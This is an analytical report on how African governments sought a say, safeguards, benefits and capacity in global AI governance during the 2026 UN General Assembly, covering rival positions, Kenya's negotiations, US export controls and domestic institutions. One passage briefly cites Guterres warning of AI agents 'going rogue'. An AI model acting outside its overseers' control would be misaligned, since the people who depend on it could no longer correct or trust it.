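Offers of training and expertise have progressed faster than offers of cash. In September 2025, Saudi Arabia and Kenya gathered governments in New York to plan a UN-supported network of AI training centres, and Cisco and Oracle agreed to help teach, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* (2025). By July 2026 more than 20 countries had nominated centres. Nominations came quickly partly because a government can nominate a university institute it already funds.

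The African Development Bank and UNDP have also launched an initiative, billed at $10 billion, that they hope will help create up to 40 million jobs in Africa by 2035. The bank warned in November 2026 that Africa was gaining little from the global AI investment boom, as Whitehead reported in *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns* (2026).

Another idea, from the UN's financing report, is for creditors to cancel a country's debt if it invests an equivalent amount in AI at home. This would keep the money in the country and save foreign currency. But the government would still have to find the same sum and spend it on AI, when it might prefer to spend it on other needs, such as nurses.

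At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This may be both the most practical offer of 2026 and one of the smallest. If Gitau's estimate is right, a single large foundation could pay for all the GPU-hours that Africa needs.

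## How the United States, China, the UN leadership and others answered

Almost everything African governments asked for in New York needed other parties to agree. Few other speakers replied to them directly, because the general debate consists of prepared speeches. But most of what the other speakers said about AI relates to at least one of the four African requests: a say in the rules, safeguards, a share of the benefits, and AI capacity.

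| Speaker | Position | African request it meets | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Encourage AI and reject global control | Benefits, if American products spread cheaply | A say, common safeguards, capacity |
| UN Secretary-General Guterres | A risk-management framework with independent oversight | A say, safeguards | Capacity, which he left to a separate fund |
| China | Shared benefits and a narrower digital divide | Benefits, some training | Safeguards, a specific say over AI |
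| Singapore | A possible UN framework convention and an AI institution | A say, safeguards | Who pays for capacity |
| Türkiye | An international legal framework | A say, safeguards | Benefits, capacity |
| Britain | Global principles and standards | Safeguards, probably voluntary | Benefits, capacity |
| France | Computing power and models in every region, and the ability to audit AI | Capacity | Who pays, and who decides |
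| Brazil | Regulation of large technology companies | Safeguards, a say through the UN | Capacity |
| India | Each country's right to build AI for its own priorities | Control at home | Help for countries that can't afford it |
| South Korea | A global AI hub | Benefits, perhaps capacity | A say |

### The American case against global control

President Donald Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also said that his government would call AI "super intelligence" from now on and that he hoped other countries would too.

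His main argument was about growth. He expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution and said he would not stifle it. Earlier in the speech, he boasted of removing unnecessary regulations and securing $21 trillion in investment commitments, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*. If AI matters as much as he thinks, a rule that delays it by a year would deprive people of great benefits, and many of them would never know what they had missed. Nigeria's case for AI in farming and healthcare depends on much the same reasoning.

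Trump also wants the United States to win the race to superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). If American companies obeyed a limit and Chinese companies evaded it, the United States would lose its lead and no one would be safer. Inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres to rule that out, and no UN body has that access.

Some evidence supports American distrust of the UN. The Global Dialogue first met almost two years after governments agreed to start it. Companies released several generations of models in that time, so a rule negotiated at that speed could be out of date before it took effect. A UN majority can also include governments that censor their citizens, and Americans have good reason not to want those governments helping to decide what an AI system may output.

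Trump prefers to rely on existing law. The Department of Justice would monitor AI, and American courts would deal with any problems, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. This is reasonable for Americans, since fraud and hacking are already crimes in the United States, but it serves a hospital in Accra poorly. The department enforces American law, and a Ghanaian court may struggle to reach a company with no office or assets in Ghana.

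Trump's argument that the danger is exaggerated is weaker. He said that the people who had predicted everyone would be dead within 12 years from global warming were now saying the same about AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Some climate activists did make wild predictions, but those are very little evidence about the danger of AI. Some of the people warning about AI run the companies that build it, though not every tech executive agrees with them. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, noted that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the fears overblown.

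Trump objects to sharing power over AI with other governments, which giving African countries a say in the rules would require. He does not object to government power over AI itself. Roytburg reports that earlier in September Trump had claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and his administration had already held up the release of an Anthropic model. Trump and Nigeria share a dislike of fear, but they are far apart on sharing power, because Nigeria asked the world to cooperate.

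American companies may still benefit African countries greatly by selling them good, cheap AI. But the reports of Trump's remarks on AI mention no money, training or technology for developing countries, so their governments would mainly be customers.

### What Guterres's framework would contain

António Guterres had spoken earlier the same day, in his last general debate address as Secretary-General. IANS reported that he said power now comes from data, computing capacity and algorithms and is highly concentrated, and that every country should have a role in managing AI through the UN. He proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

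He described the framework a piece at a time. At a press conference on 16 September he gave nearly half his remarks to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He wanted governments to reach a shared view of when increasingly powerful systems need stronger safeguards. In his Assembly speech he added that the countries leading in AI must share information about new safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He gave the fullest version to the Security Council on 24 November, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Taken together, he asked for:

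1. common baselines for frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones
2. common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks
3. the safeguards that those risks demand
4. credible, independent oversight
5. accountability for the companies that build the systems.

Common methods would let testers in Pretoria and London compare their results for the same model. Those results would determine how closely the developer must guard the model, and independent overseers would check that it did.

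The reports of his speeches don't say whether the framework would be legally binding, who would appoint the overseers, or what would happen to a company that refused to cooperate. Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue has the powers needed for independent oversight, which would require a new organisation or a much stronger mandate for an existing one. The United States voted against even the Panel's membership.

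Guterres and President Ramaphosa of South Africa want nearly the same safeguards. Both asked for independent checks and for protections that depend on the risk, and both compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Ramaphosa, however, included investment in developing countries' AI in the same package, while Guterres proposed a separate $3 billion fund. A government could therefore join Guterres's framework without paying into the fund, so poorer countries might get the rules but not the funding.

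Guterres also answered the argument for voluntary restraint, telling reporters that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses won't work, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Trump's argument about competition starts from the same problem, that nobody wants to stop while a rival carries on. He concludes that the United States should race, while Guterres concludes that governments need rules they can verify. Verification is harder than racing, but if it worked it would remove much of the reason to race.

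Guterres argued that rivals can agree, pointing out that the Cold War opponents had recognised the need to manage a shared existential risk. The United States and the Soviet Union did negotiate limits on nuclear weapons despite their deep distrust, but they negotiated the main limits on their own arsenals between themselves, without any African government. The comparison therefore gives more reason to hope for an agreement between Washington and Beijing than for a role for every country.

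Guterres was also hopeful about AI. In another speech he said that it "could compress decades of development into years", and that the real choice was between "governing by design" and "drifting by default", according to the United Nations. He wanted poor countries to get AI much sooner than they got penicillin or electricity, and Nigeria could accept nearly all of what he said.

Another of his requests could make African data centres more expensive. In July he repeated a call for all major AI companies to disclose their environmental impact and run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030, according to GDN Online. Disclosure would help governments such as Kenya's judge what a new data centre would do to their grids. The 2030 deadline would be hard to meet where data centres rely on diesel during power cuts, although Kenya already gets most of its electricity from renewable sources.

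Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to build the framework. CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) reported that major powers had increasingly bypassed the UN during his decade in charge.

### What China offers and what it gains

Vice-President Han Zheng spoke for China on 26 September and devoted one sentence to AI. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of the speech, he said countries should "develop AI for the positive and for good", narrow the digital divide and make development benefit everyone. The New Indian Express' *China, as usual, uses UN speech to promote global development* (2026) described the address as a familiar list of talking points.

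China made most of its practical offers the day before, at an event for the fifth anniversary of its Global Development Initiative, a programme of aid and cooperation. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of his remarks there, Han promised to train 10,000 engineers for developing countries over five years, in fields including transport and information technology. He named AI as a priority for future cooperation and offered a flagship project called "Digital South" to help poorer countries digitise.

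Training engineers is a better answer to African requests than a statement of principle, because a ministry that lacks engineers can use a trained one immediately, whatever happens in negotiations over global rules. China also built much of its technology industry within a generation, so its advice on catching up may be more useful than advice from countries that were never behind.

These numbers are small relative to the need, however. If China divided the 10,000 places equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, each would get about 75 engineers over five years, or 15 a year, and some of them would work on roads rather than AI. Han said the initiative had mobilised over $23 billion for more than 2,000 projects, which range from farming to energy. That averages about $11.5 million a project, roughly the cost of running 1,000 AI chips for a year.

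Han also said China had removed tariffs for every African country with which it has diplomatic relations, which leaves out Eswatini because it recognises Taiwan. Tariff-free access to the Chinese market could help African countries sell processed minerals instead of raw ore. It does little for a software company in Lagos, since tariffs apply to goods.

China gains customers and political support. Engineers who learn on Chinese equipment will probably buy more of it, and an African government that builds its networks with Chinese suppliers will find it expensive to switch. African votes have long mattered to Beijing. Han celebrated the 1971 Assembly resolution that gave the People's Republic China's seat at the UN, and African countries supplied 26 of the 76 votes for it. His attack on "decoupling" and cutting off supply chains also serves China's interests, because the United States has tried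 to deny it advanced AI chips.

None of this makes the offer a bad one, since American and European aid also serves national interests and an African government can take training from several countries at once.

China's answer on rules was vaguer. Han wanted the Global South to have more representation and voice, but he listed cyberspace, outer space and the polar regions as areas that needed better governance, and left out AI. He proposed no safeguards in either speech. Before the Assembly met, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, and China, like the United States, did not sign. South Africa would need Chinese support for its proposal to evaluate AI through BRICS, and Han offered none in either speech.

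### A treaty, principles or standards

Singapore suggested the most ambitious legal arrangement. According to Channel Africa, it raised the possibility of a UN framework convention on AI and a dedicated international institution. In this kind of treaty, governments first agree on general aims and regular meetings, then add detailed obligations in later agreements. It suits a subject that changes quickly because governments can start before they agree on the details.

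The best precedent for African countries is probably the ozone treaties. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1985 that required very little. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy ozone. Developing countries got about ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund financed by richer countries helped pay their costs. Every UN member eventually joined, including the United States. The agreement combined a say in the rules, safeguards and money, which is close to what African governments asked for on AI.

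AI would be a harder case because chemical companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals they had to give up, while a government that limits the most capable AI has no harmless substitute that does the same work. The framework convention on climate change, signed in 1992, is a less encouraging precedent. Governments needed another 23 years to reach the Paris Agreement, and the United States has left it twice.

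The institution Singapore suggested might help African governments sooner than the treaty would. If it tested models and published the results, a health ministry without a laboratory could check those results before buying a diagnostic tool. Its ability to do this would depend on the powers and staff governments gave it.

Türkiye also supported an international legal framework, while Britain called for global principles and standards. Britain's approach would be quicker because parliaments don't have to ratify principles. A government can also make a recognised standard a condition of its contracts, but a developer that sells nothing to that government could ignore it. Türkiye and Singapore came closer than Britain to the binding norms that President Boakai of Liberia wanted.

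The more than 20 leaders who had asked for binding measures could in principle begin without the United States or China by requiring any company that sells advanced AI in their countries to pass the same tests. European customers are too valuable for most companies to abandon. African buyers might then get safer products without having helped write the tests.

### Building AI outside the United States and China

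President Emmanuel Macron of France came closest to African leaders' request for capacity. He said every region should develop its own computing power, language models and AI industry, China Daily reported. He also wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". For most African governments, auditing is a more realistic aim than building a leading model, because a small team can test a system that cost billions to train.

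Macron said nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to develop advanced open-source models together, according to 정. An open-source model would suit African developers because they could adapt it without asking permission. But developing one would be expensive. If twenty governments split the $1.9 billion cost of 40,000 chips equally, each would pay $95 million, more than six times the grant that set up Rwanda's AI hub. The leading developers use far more chips.

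Richer countries would presumably contribute more, and if votes were weighted by contribution, African governments would have little say in what the model is for, including whether it was trained on Hausa or Amharic. France also has its own interests. Macron acknowledged a global race to build frontier models and said France intends to take part, so it is looking for partners and customers as well as equality.

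President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it. He announced a global AI hub that would bring together international organisations, multilateral development banks, companies and universities to apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and food security. The banks are the most promising part for African countries, because they already lend for power lines and fibre-optic cables. But the reported list of participants doesn't include developing countries' governments, and if the hub chose its projects without them, their countries could benefit but still have no say.

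India defended each country's right to develop AI that fits its own priorities. There is a strong case for this, because countries differ in language, law and needs, and a single set of global rules would probably fit rich English-speaking countries best. India has also promoted its digital public infrastructure as a model for other developing countries. Nigeria is investing in the same kind of infrastructure and is perhaps India's most natural African partner on AI.

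National choice is worth much less to a country that can't pay for the alternatives. India has over a billion people, a large technology industry and enough buying power to bargain with foreign companies, while Malawi has none of these. A right to build its own AI would change little for Malawi, and would not protect it from a dangerous system that another country chose to allow.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused a handful of technology firms of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. Failing to regulate them would be an "unforgivable historical omission", he said. Small countries have the most to gain from regulating jointly, because a company can threaten to leave a market of five million people over a law it dislikes, but it can hardly leave every developing country at once. Regulation wouldn't supply chips or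 electricity, however. Brazil and South Africa already work together in BRICS and on South Africa's proposed inequality panel, which Brazil is co-sponsoring.

Other governments shared the African governments' complaints. Malaysia's foreign minister said that the Global South can't simply become "a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions. The Maldives wanted every country to have a voice in the rules, and Saint Lucia's prime minister said that a few must not own the digital future. Tonga said it didn't need to lead every technological race but would help to shape the rules, and it asked for control over its national data.

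African governments could find allies among these countries, and they would probably disagree with each other about safeguards too. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said the greatest danger was that AI "will obey the wrong human beings perfectly", which is close to Nigeria's view that the harm comes from people. In the same debate, Guterres warned of AI agents going rogue.

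## Would a seat in the talks give African states influence?

African governments have already had a seat in one long negotiation on AI. In 2025, Kenya negotiated on behalf of the Group of 77 and China over the terms of the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. The bloc published its requests and the UN published several drafts, so we can see roughly how much influence that seat gave them.

### What Kenya's negotiators won and lost

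Iraq chaired the Group of 77 that year and read out its formal statements, while Kenya's UN mission negotiated for it. Mwaniki (2025), in *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance*, identifies Tony Oweke as the mission's lead negotiator. Kenya also had Philip Thigo, its special envoy on technology, who had sat on the UN advisory body that first proposed the Panel and the Dialogue. Mwaniki relies mostly on Kenyan officials, who had an incentive to overstate Kenya's role. But the Group of 77 (2025) thanked Kenya for eight months of "exemplary representation" when the Assembly adopted the result.

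In February 2025 the Group of 77 asked for a panel with governments in charge, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which governments elect the leadership and approve the summaries of the scientists' work line by line. It also wanted the panel to commission studies where little was known, particularly about developing countries. In March it also asked for fellowships or training, and for the Dialogue to stay in one place, because moving it every year would make it harder for poorer countries to take part.

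The table sets the main requests against the terms that the UN General Assembly adopted in August.

| What the bloc asked for | What governments agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A plenary of governments to run the Panel | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and elect their own co-chairs | Lost |
| No selection committee | The Secretary-General recommends the experts and the Assembly appoints them | Mostly won |
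| A part in nominating experts | "Due consideration" for governments' nominations | Partly won |
| Power to commission studies | Summaries of existing research | Lost |
| Fellowships or training | Encouragement to UN agencies to help countries build capacity | Lost |
| A separate government track in the Dialogue | One meeting for everybody, with a high-level segment for governments | Partly won |
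| A fixed location, apart from other meetings | Geneva and New York in turn, alongside existing conferences | Lost |
| Policy recommendations from the Dialogue | A co-chairs' summary, then "common understandings" from the second Dialogue's co-chairs | Partly won |
| Openness about funding | Donors' voluntary contributions must be public | Mostly won |

Negotiators ask for more than they expect to get, and some requests mattered much more than others, so counting the rows would be a poor way to judge the result. The bloc told the Assembly that its first priority was strong provisions on capacity-building. It got supportive language but no money. UN agencies are to help within their existing mandates and resources. Travel support for developing countries' delegates depends on voluntary contributions, so a minister from Malawi who is entitled to attend the Dialogue may need a donor to pay for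 the flight.

The European Union did better. It had consistently pressed for a scientifically independent Panel and a Dialogue open to companies and civil society, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, and it got both. Kenya was negotiating for 134 countries and the EU for 27, but size matters less in consensus negotiations because a small group can hold up the text as easily as a large one. Kenya's group could have forced a vote and probably won it. That would have produced a Panel more to the group's liking, but perhaps much less cooperation from the countries where most AI researchers work.

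The rules for choosing the Panel's members are the best evidence that bargaining changed something. A June draft from the United Nations called for due consideration of governments' nominations and allowed no more than two experts of the same nationality. The 17 July draft (United Nations, 2025) dropped both provisions. It limited only the number of experts with the same affiliation, so ten Americans from ten universities could in principle have sat on the Panel.

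The two ambassadors running the talks, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), called this the final draft and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one government presumably did, because both provisions are back in the text the Assembly adopted in August. The bloc had named participation in nominations as one of its priorities, so Kenya probably helped bring this about. But other governments may have wanted the same change, and the drafts don't record who objected.

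An earlier draft would have had the Assembly's president appoint two diplomats to lead consultations on a resolution about AI governance itself, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). That provision was also removed in July 2025 and never restored. Governments settled instead for the consultations on common understandings in 2027. When South Africa asked in September 2026 for a commitment to develop a global framework, it was trying to reopen an issue that had been closed 14 months earlier.

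Not every defeat hurt African countries. An IPCC-style panel would have given 54 African governments a place in the plenary, but also the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, any of which could have spent days arguing over a sentence. The IPCC takes five years or more over each full assessment, which would be too slow for AI. Losing the power to commission studies probably hurt African countries more. There is little research on how well AI systems work in African clinics or in most African languages, and a Panel that can only summarise existing research can't do much about that.

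When consultations on the first Dialogue began in January 2026, the Group of 77 (2026) again raised funding, saying that talks on governance must be accompanied by adequate financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, particularly from developed to developing countries. It also wanted the Dialogue to keep a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to its outcomes. In a later consultation, the group reminded the co-chairs about travel support.

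The bloc spoke again at the Geneva meeting in July. The co-chairs noted broad support for sustained investment in capacity, but the meeting did not require anyone to fund it. In 2025, too, developing countries found it much easier to get their description of the problem into a UN text than to get a commitment to fix it.

### Kenya's resolution on AI and the environment

Kenya wrote the first draft of the resolution itself in its next big negotiation, at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in December 2025. This body is separate from the General Assembly, includes all UN members and directs the work of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Naliaka (2025) reported in *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly* that Kenya presented its draft in October. Kenya wanted governments to consider AI's whole life cycle, from mining the minerals in the chips to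 disposing of old equipment.

Armenia, the EU and the EU's member states co-sponsored Kenya's draft, according to the Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7*. IISD's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) describes how many delegations thought the draft's wording on water and energy was too prescriptive, while others replied that the effects were well documented. Delegates still had no agreement on 10 December, but they kept talking informally and adopted a text two days later.

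The text no longer mentioned AI's life cycle or how much water and electricity AI consumes. Governments encouraged one another to minimise AI's environmental impact and to form partnerships that could bring developing countries more resources. They asked UNEP to report on AI's environmental benefits and risks if it could find the resources. EU officials called the text "less ambitious than what we had hoped for".

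According to *Kenya takes global lead as Amb Philip Thigo champions Africa's role*, in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, the resolution mandates support to help countries build and govern their own AI. IISD's record describes a weaker resolution, in which UNEP arranges a voluntary exchange of knowledge and governments are only encouraged to do the rest.

Writing the draft let Kenya choose the subject but not the outcome. Kenya still gained something, because UNEP now has a clear mandate to work on the subject, which it would probably have lacked without the draft. UNEP's report could help a government decide what to demand from a company that wants to build a data centre beside a river that farmers depend on.

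A seat at the talks doesn't guarantee reliable allies. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted the life cycle left out, although the Saudis and Emiratis belong to the Group of 77. On finance, Saudi Arabia insisted that money should flow mainly from developed to developing countries, which is normally the bloc's own position, while Britain and the EU wanted it to come from all sources. The Europeans therefore sided with Kenya on the environment but opposed it on finance.

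Few African countries could copy Kenya. It hosts UNEP's headquarters, has had a technology envoy since 2024, and was the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which governments compare methods of testing AI. It submitted or co-submitted four drafts at the Nairobi meeting, and three of them passed. A country whose few diplomats in New York also have to cover peacekeeping, debt and climate can't spare one for eight months of talks on AI. Even with a seat, most African states will in practice have to rely on Kenya or a country like it.

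### Who controlled access to AI in June 2026

While diplomats were preparing for the Geneva Dialogue, the US government was deciding who could use some of the world's best models. An executive order in June set up what the government called a voluntary framework, giving it access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these measures as licensing in practice.

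Export controls are national laws on what companies may send or sell abroad, and they can cover software. An American company that defies them risks prosecution. A start-up in Kampala that had built its product on one of the withdrawn models would have had to switch to another or wait 19 days, and no African government had a vote on the matter.

A UN seat probably couldn't have done much about it that month. The General Assembly can't overrule the Commerce Department, and the United States can veto Security Council resolutions. The Global Dialogue first met five days after the models became available again.

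A seat might achieve more over several years. African governments could press for an agreement that any country restricting a widely used model gives notice first, exempts hospitals and other essential services, and explains its decision afterwards. Washington might see some advantage in even a voluntary agreement, because customers who fear being cut off have a reason to buy Chinese models or download one that nobody can withdraw. But President Trump has rejected international control of AI in principle, so African diplomats would probably have to wait for a different president.

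In 2025, two American decisions worsened and then improved African buyers' prospects of getting advanced AI chips, and African governments had little to do with either. In January the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying the chips. The 18 allies in the top tier faced few limits, and none of them was African. The Trump administration scrapped the rule four months later.

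American controls may sometimes protect Africans. If government testers find a dangerous flaw in a model before its release, users in Lagos benefit from a check that Nigeria couldn't have done itself. But Nigerians have to trust that the testers considered their interests.

Tech Policy Press' *Africa is writing AI rules faster than the world notices* argues that lasting influence is more likely to come from shared purchasing standards, common rules on data and collective bargaining with suppliers. This looks right for many everyday problems. If ten health ministries bought the same diagnostic tool together, they could demand the right to test it, notice of any changes and a backup model that keeps working if the main one becomes unavailable. A contract can't override American export law, but it can require the supplier to plan for it. The ministries could start without anyone's permission,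 but they would need lawyers and engineers who know what to ask for.

### Do weak institutions at home matter more?

Sandra Tombe and Naomi Kilungu make the main case for focusing on AI governance within Africa in an April 2026 brief for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They accept that Africa needs global rules on AI, particularly for sharing knowledge and controlling autonomous weapons, but argue that such rules are not enough because people experience AI's harms locally and their own government may be causing them.

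One of their two cases is Kenya's crackdown on the 2024 tax protests. Many of the accounts promoting the government's side were created that June and July. They posted duplicate text within minutes of one another, and some used AI-generated faces as profile pictures. Other AI-generated images showed protesters waving Russian flags, to suggest foreign meddling. Tombe and Kilungu attribute this to the state, although duplicate posts don't prove who paid for them. The government's critics also used AI to deceive, and a fake video of President Ruto admitting failure went viral.

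The worst abuses had little to do with AI. Kenya's national human rights commission recorded 82 detentions after June 2024, and at least 29 people were still missing in early 2025. By then Kenyan diplomats had begun negotiating a UN resolution that lists human rights among the Dialogue's subjects. Kenya's place in the talks did nothing for the people who had disappeared, though it would be unfair to blame the diplomats for what the police did.

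The other case is Ethiopia. After the country inaugurated its huge dam on the Blue Nile in September 2025, a former state minister posted an AI-generated video celebrating it and urging Ethiopia to acquire Assab, a port in neighbouring Eritrea. Similar videos, set to AI-generated patriotic songs, showed Ethiopian warships and soldiers taking the port. Ethiopia is landlocked, and its prime minister has called its position a "geographic prison", so Eritreans have good reason to take such videos seriously.

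Tombe and Kilungu use Ethiopia to show the harm weak institutions do, but the example also supports the case for international talks. A strong, independent regulator in Addis Ababa might restrain Ethiopian officials. Eritreans can't create that regulator, and no Eritrean law applies to a video made in Ethiopia. For protection, Eritreans would need an agreement between countries, which international talks are meant to produce.

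The remedy in the brief is independent oversight bodies that can investigate the state. The African Union already calls for them in its AI strategy, but Tombe and Kilungu found none on the continent. Kenya has a task force, Mauritius a working group, and Egypt and Zambia national councils, but all belong to their governments.

Strategies are more common, and OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 African countries that had one as of April 2026. But iAfrica (2026) reported that the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi organisation that works on digital law, found governments were writing strategies faster than they were building institutions to carry them out. The Lawyers Hub proposed a $200 million fund for AI governance in Africa. Split equally among 54 countries, that is about $3.7 million each, enough to employ seven specialists at $100,000 a year for five years. Seven specialists could make a real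 difference to a regulator that has none, and the whole fund is less than 7% of the UN's $3 billion target for AI capacity.

Many African states don't take seats already open to them, which is the brief's most awkward finding for supporters of an African seat. Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that any state can join. Only 25 African states have joined, and 17 took part in its 2024 meetings on the subject. The African Union didn't attend, although other regional and civil society organisations did. Participation was this low even though armed drones have been used in Libya, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan. Neither Washington nor Beijing was keeping African states out. Some governments may lack the staff, and others may not want limits on weapons they are buying.

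### How international rules can build institutions

Defenders of international rules can reply that governments often build institutions under pressure from abroad. In February 2023 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, put South Africa and Nigeria on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring. Listing makes foreign banks warier and raises the cost of doing business. Both governments tightened their laws and gave investigators more resources, and both came off the list in October 2025. Neither would probably have moved so fast without that pressure.

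International courts can also help when the state itself violates people's rights. In 2020 the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled that Togo had violated freedom of expression by shutting down the internet during protests in 2017. Togolese campaigners could take the case there because their government had joined a treaty years earlier. A similar treaty covering AI might have been useful to Kenyan protesters in 2024.

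This is a good argument against the view that international rules are pointless until domestic institutions are strong, but it makes a weaker case for the UN's current bodies. The Task Force can hurt a country's economy and the ECOWAS court can issue a binding judgment, while the Panel writes reports and the Dialogue holds a two-day meeting. The Panel and the Dialogue are most likely to contribute evidence and advice that a small regulator couldn't afford to produce itself.

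These rules also didn't depend on giving African countries much say. South Africa is the only African member of the Task Force, and it was still put on the list. So African states could in principle get stronger institutions from AI rules that others wrote.

They would be taking a risk, however. Banks responded to the money-laundering standards partly by dropping customers who seemed too much trouble, including money-transfer firms that migrants use to send wages home. People without formal identity papers also found it harder to open accounts. If governments of countries with more such people had helped write the standards, they might have noticed the problem sooner. AI rules could go wrong in the same way, for example by requiring safety tests that exist only in English. Perhaps the most convincing practical argument for an African seat is that it could stop others from making avoidable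 mistakes that harm African countries, even though it won't give African governments control of AI.

Competent institutions at home would also make a seat in the talks more useful. An engineer who can tell a health minister that a diagnostic tool fails on Ugandan patients can tell a UN meeting the same thing. A delegation without such a person can still vote, but mostly on drafts written by others.

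### What the Assembly did after September

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, reported that it also supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue.

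Russia wrote the draft. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a Russian state media report, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the committee had approved it despite Western opposition. Chumakov also told Russian media that AI must not become the monopoly of a few states or companies, and the draft calls for wider access for developing countries, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. Any of the African leaders who spoke in September could have said the same.

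Yet even if every yes vote except Russia's came from the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, more than 50 of its members did not support the draft. Some may have objected more to the sponsor than to the text. The published totals don't show how African states voted, but the margin was only 22 votes, and Africa has 54. African governments could very probably have decided the result if they had agreed on a position.

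The vote is a bad sign for the talks in 2027. In February, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the Panel's members. This time, 57 countries opposed a text supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, including the EU's members, even though the EU had welcomed the creation of both bodies. The two votes were on different questions, and almost any draft sponsored by Russia would have lost some European votes. But the second Dialogue's co-chairs have to find common understandings among all these governments, and African states will get little from a majority that leaves out most of the countries with the money and the computing power.

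After a committee approves a draft resolution, the full Assembly has to vote on it separately, usually in December. The Assembly normally follows the committee, since the same 193 states belong to both. Some headlines reported the committee's vote as adoption by the Assembly.

The Russian draft, as the press described it, is not the commitment to a global framework that South Africa asked for. Reports of the committee vote don't mention South Africa's request, and nothing confirms that the Assembly has adopted such a commitment. But the session runs until September 2027, and South Africa could still introduce its own text or try to get its wording into the common understandings that governments are due to negotiate in the spring.
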